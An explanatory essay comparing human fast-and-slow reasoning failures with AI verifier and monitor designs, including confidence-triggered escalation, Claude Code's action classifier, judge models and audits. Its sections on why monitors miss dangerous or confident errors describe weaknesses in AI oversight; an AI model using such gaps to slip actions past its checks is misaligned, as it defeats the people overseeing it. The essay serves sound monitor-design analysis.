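# When does a slow deliberative monitor fail to catch a fast generator's mistakes?

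## What do a mind that checks its intuitions and an AI system that checks its outputs have in common?

In many AI systems, a generator, usually a large language model, produces an answer, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker may be another model, the same model on a second pass, conventional software or a person. Developers add it to catch the generator's mistakes, and it is usually slower and more deliberate than the generator. Psychologists describe human reasoning similarly. A quick intuition supplies a first answer, and slower reflection sometimes corrects it. Since the 1970s, they have also studied cases in which reflection fails to correct a wrong intuition. That work may help predict which errors an AI checker will miss.

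### The bat-and-ball puzzle

The best-known example is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is priced at $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who first discussed the problem, explain that the sum "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents" (quoted in Drossbucket's 2018 blog essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*).

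The right answer is 5 cents, and one line of addition shows that 10 cents is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is the required $1.10.

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined the puzzle with two similar ones and gave the set to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them got all three problems wrong and 17% got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the highest-scoring site, fewer than half got all three right. Poor arithmetic does not explain this well, because people did far better on a problem with the same structure but no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

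Many of those who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle thought of the wrong answer first. Frederick found "10 cents" crossed out next to "5 cents" in the margins, and never the reverse. He adds that catching the error in this problem amounts to solving it, since nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents answers 5 cents. The people who missed the problem had little sense that anything was wrong. They guessed that 92% of others would get it right, while those who had solved it guessed 62%.

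### Type 1 and Type 2 processes

Psychologists call quick thinking Type 1 and slow thinking Type 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define each type by two features. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever the right stimulus appears, and they make little demand on working memory, the limited store in which a person holds and manipulates information. Type 2 processes depend on working memory, and they let a person keep a supposition, such as "suppose the ball did cost 10 cents", separate from a belief and reason about what would follow from it.

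Other contrasts, such as fast against slow or unconscious against conscious, usually accompany the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking but don't define it. Evans and Stanovich also stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because they suggest that the brain has only two systems, when it probably has many. And they reject the idea that Type 1 thinking produces the errors and Type 2 thinking the right answers. A well-practised intuition is often correct, and careful reasoning can introduce its own biases, so slowness alone doesn't make a second step reliable.

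In a parallel model, which the psychologist Steven Sloman proposed, Type 1 and Type 2 processes run side by side and the person settles any conflict between them at the end. Evans and Stanovich prefer a default-interventionist model, in which Type 1 processes supply a default answer that stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. They argue mainly that working memory is too scarce to use on every question, so a person reserves it for cases that seem difficult, new or important. The feeling of rightness, a sense of how likely a first answer is to be correct, also affects whether the person thinks again.

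Override means replacing a first answer after deliberation. Psychologists still argue about how much human reasoning works this way, and Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, concede that older work exaggerated how often override happens. One consequence of the default-interventionist model still matters for AI. When no one intervenes, the first answer goes through, and from the outside it looks the same as an answer that passed a check.

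### Kinds of AI checker

In the simplest arrangement, one model judges another's answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a generator as a model that takes a problem *x* and produces a response *r*. The checker, which the paper calls a verifier, takes both and returns *V*(*x*, *r*), equal to 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The checkers in the study write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can use such a checker as a filter, sampling many answers to one problem and keeping those it accepts. The hope is that checking is often easier than solving. For instance, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the result is easy.

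A model can also review its own answer, which is the closest match to a person thinking twice. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) objects to treating this as a separate deliberative system, because the same generator produces both the model's step-by-step text and its answers. On this view, more output from that generator cannot supply an exact check on each step. A second attempt can still catch a slip, but the objection gives a reason to expect shared blind spots, meaning kinds of error that the generator makes and the checker regularly misses.

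Checking every answer is expensive, so some systems call the full checker only for doubtful cases. These systems need a trigger, a rule or signal that decides whether the checker examines an answer at all. The AI company Anthropic uses one in Claude Code, a programming tool in which its Claude model runs commands and edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

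- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the user's own project.
- Most other actions go to a fast filter, a model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict without writing out any reasoning.
- If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

This is the AI design that most resembles the default-interventionist model, because it deliberates only when something prompts it. Other developers use a similar split to save time. *DualSpec* (2026) discusses "speculate-verify" systems, in which a process that uses little compute drafts a research agent's next action and a second step verifies it. The drafter may be a smaller model, or the same model with its reasoning switched off. Most of these systems draft every action in the same way, but the agents reason for much longer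 when choosing a web search than when choosing a page to open, so a shortcut that is safe for one action may be risky for another.

A checker can also rely on tools. In *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (2025), a language model proposes the next pieces of a text, and a constraint solver, a program that enforces exact rules, removes the candidates that would break them. The paper compares the model to System 1 and the solver to System 2. The solver runs the main loop and calls the model for suggestions, which reverses the human arrangement. This removes the risk that the check never begins, but the solver still enforces only the rules that someone has written down.

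Finally, the checker may be a person. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and Anthropic reports that they accepted 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so that figure is not an error rate. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default on several plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions than under manual approval. For that comparison, a model graded sessions that Anthropic's own safety systems had flagged, so the result is at best suggestive evidence about how well people check.

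### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can pass a wrong answer or refuse a right one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it refuses. Anthropic measured both for the Claude Code checker. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, and it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. If a harmless action counts as a right answer and a dangerous one as a wrong answer, those percentages give roughly these counts:

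| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (harmless action) | 9,960 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answer (dangerous action) | 9 | 43 | 52 |

The false rejection rate is 40 out of 10,000 and the false acceptance rate is 9 out of 52. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. The checker gave the correct verdict about 99.5% of the time, but a checker that accepted everything would also have scored about 99.5%, because the table contains so few dangerous actions. Anthropic collected the two sets separately, so their proportions don't reflect everyday use. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On that measure, Anthropic's checker scores about 91%, and one that accepts everything scores 50%.

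The 17% figure is also much less certain than the 0.4%. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Dangerous actions in real sessions are rare and someone has to find and label them, so there is often the least data on the error that matters most.

Published work uses "false negative" for opposite errors. Anthropic counts a detected danger as a "positive", so a false negative is a dangerous action that the checker let through (a false acceptance). Zhou and colleagues count a correct answer as a "positive", so a false negative is a correct answer that the checker refused (a false rejection). They report a true positive rate and a true negative rate, which can be subtracted from one to get the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, respectively.

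### Why people fail to override a wrong answer

An error rate shows how often a checker fails, but not why. *The whys and whens of individual differences in thinking biases* (De Neys and Bonnefon, 2013) sorts explanations of biased thinking into failures of storage, monitoring and inhibition. In a storage failure, the person lacks the knowledge that the problem requires. In a monitoring failure, they have the knowledge but don't notice that their first answer conflicts with it. In an inhibition failure, they notice the conflict but give the first answer anyway. Keith Stanovich calls the necessary knowledge and rules "mindware", and uses "detection" for monitoring and "override" for inhibition.

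Stanovich (2020), in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, places these failures on a scale of how well a person has learned the relevant rule. At the bottom, the person has not learned the rule, so nothing conflicts with the intuition and they cannot notice a problem. Slightly higher, the person has learned the rule but does not think to apply it. Higher still, the person notices the conflict, and the outcome depends on whether they succeed in overriding the intuition. At the top, practice has made the rule automatic, so the right answer comes to mind first and there is nothing to override.

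Stanovich counts an error as an override failure only if Type 2 thinking took place and failed to override the Type 1 response, a distinction that earlier writers often blurred. The chapter illustrates this with the "Linda" problem, which describes a politically active young woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this but still reported an inner voice protesting that Linda could not be just a bank teller. Giving in to that voice would have been an override failure. Most people who choose the wrong option feel no such struggle, and Stanovich classes their error as reliance on Type 1 processes.

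There is also an intermediate case, in which a person does engage in Type 2 thinking but follows only the most obvious line of thought and ignores the alternatives. Stanovich treats this as a form of cognitive miserliness, the tendency to use the cheapest thinking that yields an answer. For an AI checker it deserves a question of its own, because a checker that never ran needs a different repair from one that ran and examined the wrong thing. With that addition the human failures give four questions to ask of any checker:

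| Question for the checker | Human failure | Example from the bat-and-ball puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Type 2 thinking never starts | The person writes "10 cents" and moves on |
| Does it look at the right thing? | Thinking starts but misses the conflict | The person confirms that $1.00 and 10 cents make $1.10, and never tests the difference |
| Does it know enough? | Mindware is missing | The person takes "$1.00 more than the ball" to mean that the bat costs $1.00 |
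| Does its verdict follow from what it found? | The person detects the conflict and the override fails | The person sees that the total comes to $1.20 and still answers 10 cents |

The questions overlap, at least for people. Stanovich suggests that knowing a rule well and noticing that it applies may be a single process. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested the connection on 196 adults. They solved reasoning problems in which the tempting answer was wrong, and then neutral problems that showed how automatically they could apply the same rules. They got only about one in four of the first set right, yet they were less confident than on matching problems where the tempting answer was correct. So they seem to have sensed a conflict that they didn't act on. But people with more automatic knowledge were better at detecting the conflict on only one of the measures.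 This seems to weaken Stanovich's claim that the possible failures fall along one scale, though the list of failures could still be correct.

Knowledge is easier to measure separately in an AI checker. Zhou and colleagues give the checking model the same problems to solve from scratch and record how often it succeeds. If a model can solve a problem but still accepts a wrong solution to it, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the error, and the answer to one of the other three questions probably does.

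### How far the likeness goes

The likeness between human and AI checking is a hypothesis that needs testing one failure at a time. Similar mistakes are only weak evidence for it. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) recall that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, often answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle, the same wrong answer many people give. They call the parallel with human thinking "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs and leaves open what happens in between. They also note that people shift between quick and slow thinking as the situation demands, while a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons.

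To test whether more reasoning protects a model from influence, they had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set high. Some agents saw a preselected product, which is supposed to work on Type 1 processes. Others saw a cue about what other people choose, which is supposed to work on Type 2. Both cues shifted the agents' choices. More reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product, mainly in the larger models, and strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller ones.

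This result fits Evans and Stanovich's warning that deliberation can introduce its own biases. But these agents were making their own choices rather than examining someone else's answer, so the result bears on deliberation in general and only indirectly on checking. A direct test has to take a condition under which people fail to override a wrong answer and measure whether an AI checker's false acceptance rate rises under the same condition.

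## When does the check never start?

In people, whether slow thinking starts seems to depend largely on how right the first answer feels. In an AI system that checks only some answers, the trigger for a check is often a measure of the generator's confidence. Both arrangements let through wrong answers that come with high confidence, however good the checker is.

### The feeling of rightness

Thompson (2010), in *Instinct vs Reason*, writes that an intuition has two aspects, the answer and a judgment of how right it feels. On this view, the feeling of rightness determines how likely a person is to think further.

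Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested the idea in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), using a two-response method:

1. The participant reads a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind.
2. The participant rates how right that answer feels.
3. The participant takes as long as they like to reconsider, then gives a final answer.

The method measures Type 2 thinking by how long a person spends reconsidering and whether the answer changes. Separate groups solved "if p, then q" arguments (60 people), a three-term version (48), base-rate problems (128) and syllogisms (64). A typical base-rate problem describes someone who sounds like a doctor but comes from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. The description suggests "doctor", but the numbers usually make "nurse" more likely.

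On all four tasks, people who gave a low rating spent longer rethinking and changed their answers more often. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the use of response times in psychology, cites the same negative correlation between the feeling and reasoning time in several of Thompson's studies. People therefore reconsider least when they feel most sure, but the correlation doesn't show that the feeling causes the difference, since a hard problem could both lower the rating and lengthen the thinking.

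The feeling of rightness tracked answer fluency, which is how quickly and easily the first answer came. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, separated this from perceptual fluency, the ease of reading the problem. In their first two experiments, answer fluency reliably predicted the feeling of rightness on conditional and base-rate problems. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took to enter an answer, and this changed neither the feeling nor the amount of reflection. The feeling therefore probably depends on how quickly people think of an answer, not how quickly they can enter it.

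Fluency is often a sensible guide, because well-practised answers come quickly and are usually right, but some wrong answers come just as quickly. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the easy split of $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents produces the wrong answer and makes it feel right, so people have no reason to check it. This fits Frederick's finding that people who missed the puzzle thought nearly everyone would solve it.

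### Uncertainty between competing intuitions

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking*, gives a different account of what starts deliberation. If only Type 2 thinking could produce the right answer, and only a conflict with that answer could start Type 2 thinking, then Type 2 thinking would never start. De Neys concludes that Type 1 processes must sometimes suggest the right answer too. For instance, someone who has used fractions for years may have an intuition about proportions as well as one about raw numbers.

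Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the person has practised the underlying knowledge. For two intuitions with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂, De Neys suggests this measure of uncertainty:

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Deliberation starts when *U* reaches a threshold and continues until *U* falls below it. The following cases use an illustrative threshold of 0.6:

| Situation | Strengths | Uncertainty | Does deliberation start? |
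|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong intuition dominates a right one | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| The two are closely matched | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Only one intuition arises, and it is strong | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| No intuition arises | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The top row explains how someone can know the relevant rule, and even sense that an answer is questionable, without stopping to check it: the rule doesn't come to mind strongly enough to compete with that answer. The formula also implies that a check can end too early. Suppose a wrong intuition is slightly stronger than the right one, and the person looks for reasons to support the wrong one. Any reasons they find widen the gap, and deliberation stops if *U* falls below the threshold. If they find none, the gap can narrow and deliberation can last longer.

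In their reply, *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) argue that this mostly renames an existing theory. Uncertainty is roughly the inverse of the feeling of rightness, and Thompson's work already treats conflict between answers as one of the things that weaken that feeling. They add that dual-process theorists long ago gave up the assumption that only Type 2 thinking can produce correct answers.

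Newman and Thompson also raise a case that De Neys's formula handles badly. Most people asked whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana feel certain that it is not, even if they can't name the real capital (Gaborone). Similarly, a firefighter may leave a building because of a sudden, strong feeling that something is wrong. Newman and Thompson say that a strong feeling of wrongness is itself a cue to act, whereas under the formula only weak or closely matched intuitions trigger deliberation. Pennycook (2023), in *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, also doubts that uncertainty is the only trigger, arguing that people sometimes deliberate when it is low.

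Both accounts imply that a strong wrong intuition with no serious rival will usually go unchecked, so the dispute matters less for predicting missed errors than for designing a trigger. A single confidence score for an answer resembles the feeling of rightness, while a measure of disagreement among several attempts is closer to De Neys's competing intuitions. The fast filter in Claude Code resembles a feeling of wrongness, since it flags actions that look dangerous regardless of the generator's confidence.

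### How the trigger limits the checker

Many AI systems accept an answer if the generator's confidence is above a threshold and escalate it to a checker otherwise. The share of errors that such a system catches is the product of two numbers:

share of errors caught = share of errors that reach the checker × share of those that the checker rejects

Suppose that a generator gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The trigger escalates 200 answers, which contain 50 of the errors, and the checker rejects 80% of the wrong answers it examines. The system then catches 50% × 80% = 40% of the errors:

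| What happens to the wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| The trigger never escalates it | 50 |
| The checker examines it and accepts it | 10 |
| The checker examines it and rejects it | 40 |

A test of the checker alone would give a false acceptance rate of 20%. The rate for the whole system is 60%, because 60 of the 100 wrong answers get through. A perfect checker would catch 50 errors instead of 40. A better trigger could increase the number further. If the 200 escalated answers contained 80 of the errors, the original checker would catch 64 of them without having to check more answers.

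The checker's rejection rate has to be measured on the errors that reach it, which are the ones where the generator had low confidence. These may be easier or harder to recognise than errors in general, so a rate from an ordinary benchmark, where the checker examines everything, may not apply.

Published figures for caught errors may include errors that nobody corrected. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which studies a system for sorting legal cases, counts an error as caught once the system escalates it. In the example above, that would give 50% rather than 40%. The two ways of counting give the same result only if the reviewer never accepts a wrong answer.

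### Errors that a model repeats

A system can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, and escalate the answer if the attempts disagree. This catches errors only if they vary between attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same. They took a model's most likely answer and 15 more answers generated with some randomness. If the most likely answer was wrong and the other 15 meant the same thing, they classed it as a self-consistent error.

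Nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

So a trigger based on disagreement can become less useful as the generator improves. Suppose a small model makes 150 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 50 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that disagreement could reveal falls from 75% to 50%. All nine models date from 2024, and today's leading models may not follow the same trend.

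Tan and colleagues then tested four families of error detector. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
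| Answer probability | How probable the model's own wording was | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free detector of inconsistent errors, but it did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent ones. When an error is self-consistent, the model's repeated answers by definition show no disagreement, so in De Neys's terms no rival intuition arises. Some right answers vary a little, so the detector rates them as more likely to be wrong than an error the model always repeats.

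The probe held up best, which suggests that the model's internal activity contains some information about the error that its answers don't. Adding a second probe, on a different model that read the same answer, raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

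### Confidence-based escalation in 2026

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. Jev, a TypeSafe model, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Li and colleagues asked it which of two responses was better and accepted its verdict if its probability for the chosen response was at least 0.9. Otherwise, they sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra, a slower and much more expensive OpenAI model.

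Jev is a judge here, but this report treats it as the generator because it supplies the first answer. GPT-6, the checker, judges each pair without access to Jev's verdict, and its verdict replaces Jev's.

Li and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs. Most came from RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary comparisons, and the rest from JudgeBench, which has harder problems in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Random escalation would send the checker the same share of errors as of pairs, so the last column shows how much better the trigger did than chance:

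| Pairs | Share escalated | Share of Jev's errors escalated | Improvement over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 82% | 3.3 times |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 85% | 2.7 times |

By the same measure, the trigger in the worked example scores 2.5, because it escalated 50% of the errors and 20% of all answers. Overall, Li and colleagues' combined system was right on 93.4% of pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%. On JudgeBench, though, the trigger escalated most of the errors mainly because it escalated most of the pairs.

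The formula gives a rough estimate of what share of Jev's errors the system corrected on the hard problems. In a separate comparison on all 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 gave the right verdict on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, or 80%. If it did equally well on the escalated errors, the system corrected about 90% × 80% = 72% of Jev's errors. The trigger missed about 10%, and GPT-6 would have repeated the other 18%, making it the larger source of missed errors.

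Other models give a less useful confidence signal. Li and colleagues also recorded what share of each model's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more and so would go unchecked at this threshold. The share was 21% on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench for Jev, 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less reliable overall. GPT-6 makes so few errors on JudgeBench that only 2.0% of its confident verdicts there were wrong, compared with 6.5% of Jev's.

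Confidence also became less informative when something misled the model. The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.76 on pairs where the worse response was more elaborately written, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in the same style. When Jev judged the accuracy of general prose without a reference text, the AUROC was 0.50, so no confidence threshold would have helped. Its average confidence on those items was 0.91, yet it agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them.

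Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found a similar limit in eight models of the same kind, including Jev. They added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them. Across most of their tests, the cues reversed 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. They measured confidence before adding the cue, so this result doesn't show how confident the models were afterwards. Models with better-calibrated probabilities were not less biased.

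A threshold that works on one kind of task may fail on another. In one test, Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold for escalating to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The threshold, 0.7, did well on RewardBench, but on JudgeBench the system escalated only 28.5% of pairs and was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. For a later live test on two new sets of difficult problems, they used a stricter rule and 100 labelled pairs from each set. That system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

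*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for checking claims against retrieved documents. With 65% of claims escalated, the system accepted 27 of 198 unsupported claims, compared with 28 for the stronger model alone, and cost 28% less. A threshold can look better than it is if chosen on the same claims used for scoring. Balanced accuracy was 75.8% with that method and 74.1% when the threshold was chosen on separate claims.

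Lowering the bar for escalation doesn't always help, because the next model can overturn a right answer. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), some systems did best when they escalated 20–30% of items and got worse beyond that, and one did best when it escalated nothing. Escalation also doesn't help when neither model can answer correctly. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and stopped testing triggers there because the larger model added too little.

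### Random audits

Operators can't easily tell how many errors the trigger misses, because nobody examines the answers it accepts. One remedy is to check a random sample of those answers. The sample doesn't depend on the generator's confidence, so it is as likely to include a confident error as any other accepted answer.

In the worked example, the trigger leaves 800 answers unchecked, and 50 of them are wrong. Auditing 10% of the 800 would add 80 checks. On average, the sample would contain 5 errors, and the checker would reject 4. That is 20 checks per error caught, compared with 5 for the answers the trigger escalated. Auditing all 800 would catch 40 of the 50 errors, but it would multiply the total number of checks by five and make the trigger unnecessary.

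Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs relative to a check. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* makes a similar comparison between the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a human review. Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejected answers, an audit in this example is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 20 times as much as a check. For the escalated answers, the threshold is only 5 times.

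Random checks also work less well than a confidence trigger. Li and colleagues compared the two at equal cost on 4,850 items. The system that used Jev's confidence to decide when to escalate was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for one that escalated at random.

The stronger argument for audits is that they measure how many errors the trigger misses. If 5 of the 80 audited answers are wrong, then probably between 3% and 14% of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, or roughly 20 to 110. That range is wide, but it could show that a threshold is much too permissive, and results from repeated audits can be pooled to narrow it.

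This estimate assumes that the auditor recognises every error it examines. An auditor that rejects only 80% of them would find 4 instead of 5 and underestimate the problem. The bias could be far larger for confident errors, since another model may make the same ones. In Li and colleagues' data, Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of 1, and about 50 were wrong according to the benchmark labels. GPT-6 and Jev were right or wrong together on all but two verdicts, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two of those errors. Many of the apparent errors may be faulty labels, because most of these items probably came from a benchmark where human reviewers found that faulty labels were common.

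Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern when models graded text against written criteria. They had three language models grade the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, which may explain some of the overlap. Even so, an audit by a similar model could show that the trigger misses almost nothing only because both models make the same mistakes. An audit would be more trustworthy if it used evidence from outside the models, such as running the code, consulting the original document or asking an expert, but each check would usually take more work.

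## Why do checkers pass wrong answers that sound right?

Even a checker that examines an answer can pass a wrong one because it sounds right. Psychologists call the human version belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. They disagree about whether believable conclusions make people reason less well or only make them more willing to accept them. The answer matters for AI checkers because a stricter threshold for passing answers can offset a willingness to accept them but can't supply missing reasoning.

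### Belief bias in people

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, use this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- All flowers have petals.
- All roses have petals.
- Therefore, all roses are flowers.

The conclusion of the argument about roses is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The same pattern would prove that all cats are dogs, since all dogs are mammals and all cats are mammals. Many people still call the argument about roses valid, which would mean that its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

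The standard experiments come from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They took one valid and one invalid pattern of argument and swapped the terms to make each conclusion believable or unbelievable. For example, "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable and "some cigarettes are not addictive" is not. Students then said whether each conclusion followed. The table shows how often they accepted it:

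| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 8% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions at the same 92% rate. The second experiment showed that this bias toward believable conclusions did not depend on embedding the premises in a prose passage or on asking students to explain their answers. In the third, the researchers told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

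In all three experiments, believability made more difference to invalid arguments than to valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if the conclusion seems unbelievable. A believable error would then go unchecked in the same way as a confident one. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people do examine the logic but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. They may accept a conclusion because the premises allow it, even though the premises don't require it.

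Evans and colleagues had some evidence on this because many of their students thought aloud. If selective scrutiny were the main cause, students should have ignored the premises much more often when they believed the conclusion. But they mentioned only the conclusion on 43% of problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference too small to explain the gap in acceptance rates.

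The recordings also show that reasoning from the premises reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Students who talked only about the conclusion accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Those who started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion still accepted 54%.

### Criterion and discriminability

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and its readiness to accept answers. It assumes that each answer gives the checker an impression of some strength. Right answers tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The checker accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a cut-off, called the criterion.

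Two error rates are enough to estimate both quantities. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and let *R* be its false rejection rate. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

*c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A checker that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones therefore has a *d*′ of about 2 and a *c* of 0.

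Discriminability, *d*′, is the distance in strength between the average right answer and the average wrong one. When it is 0, the checker cannot tell them apart. The simplest form of the theory assumes that right and wrong answers vary equally in strength, and under that assumption a *d*′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. The criterion, *c*, is 0 when the checker accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones, negative when it accepts more readily, and positive when it rejects more readily.

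The Claude Code checker shows why both *d*′ and *c* matter. It rejected 43 of 52 dangerous actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 3.6 and a *c* of about −0.9. Its criterion is lenient, but it misses relatively few dangerous actions because it separates them well from harmless ones. A checker with the same criterion and a *d*′ near 0.6 would miss more than 70% of wrong answers.

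### Does believability impair reasoning?

Most theories of belief bias predict that people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. The 1983 results seem to confirm this. In the first experiment, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but no more often when it was believable.

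In 2010, the psychologists Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected that subtracting acceptance rates is a poor measure of reasoning. Suppose that a person's *d*′ is always 2, but believable conclusions move their criterion from 0 to −1:

| Conclusion | *d*′ | *c* | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
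| Believable | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |

The difference between the two acceptance rates shrinks by 20 points, although the person's ability to tell the arguments apart has not changed. Dubé, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each verdict, and these ratings show how the two rates change together as the criterion moves. They concluded that believability changes only how readily people accept an argument.

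In 2011, Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied with a reanalysis of the same data and older results. They argued that, for simple "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, the two acceptance rates follow a straight line rather than the curve that signal detection theory predicts. They concluded that belief bias is more than a readiness to accept, and that the results fit the misinterpreted necessity account.

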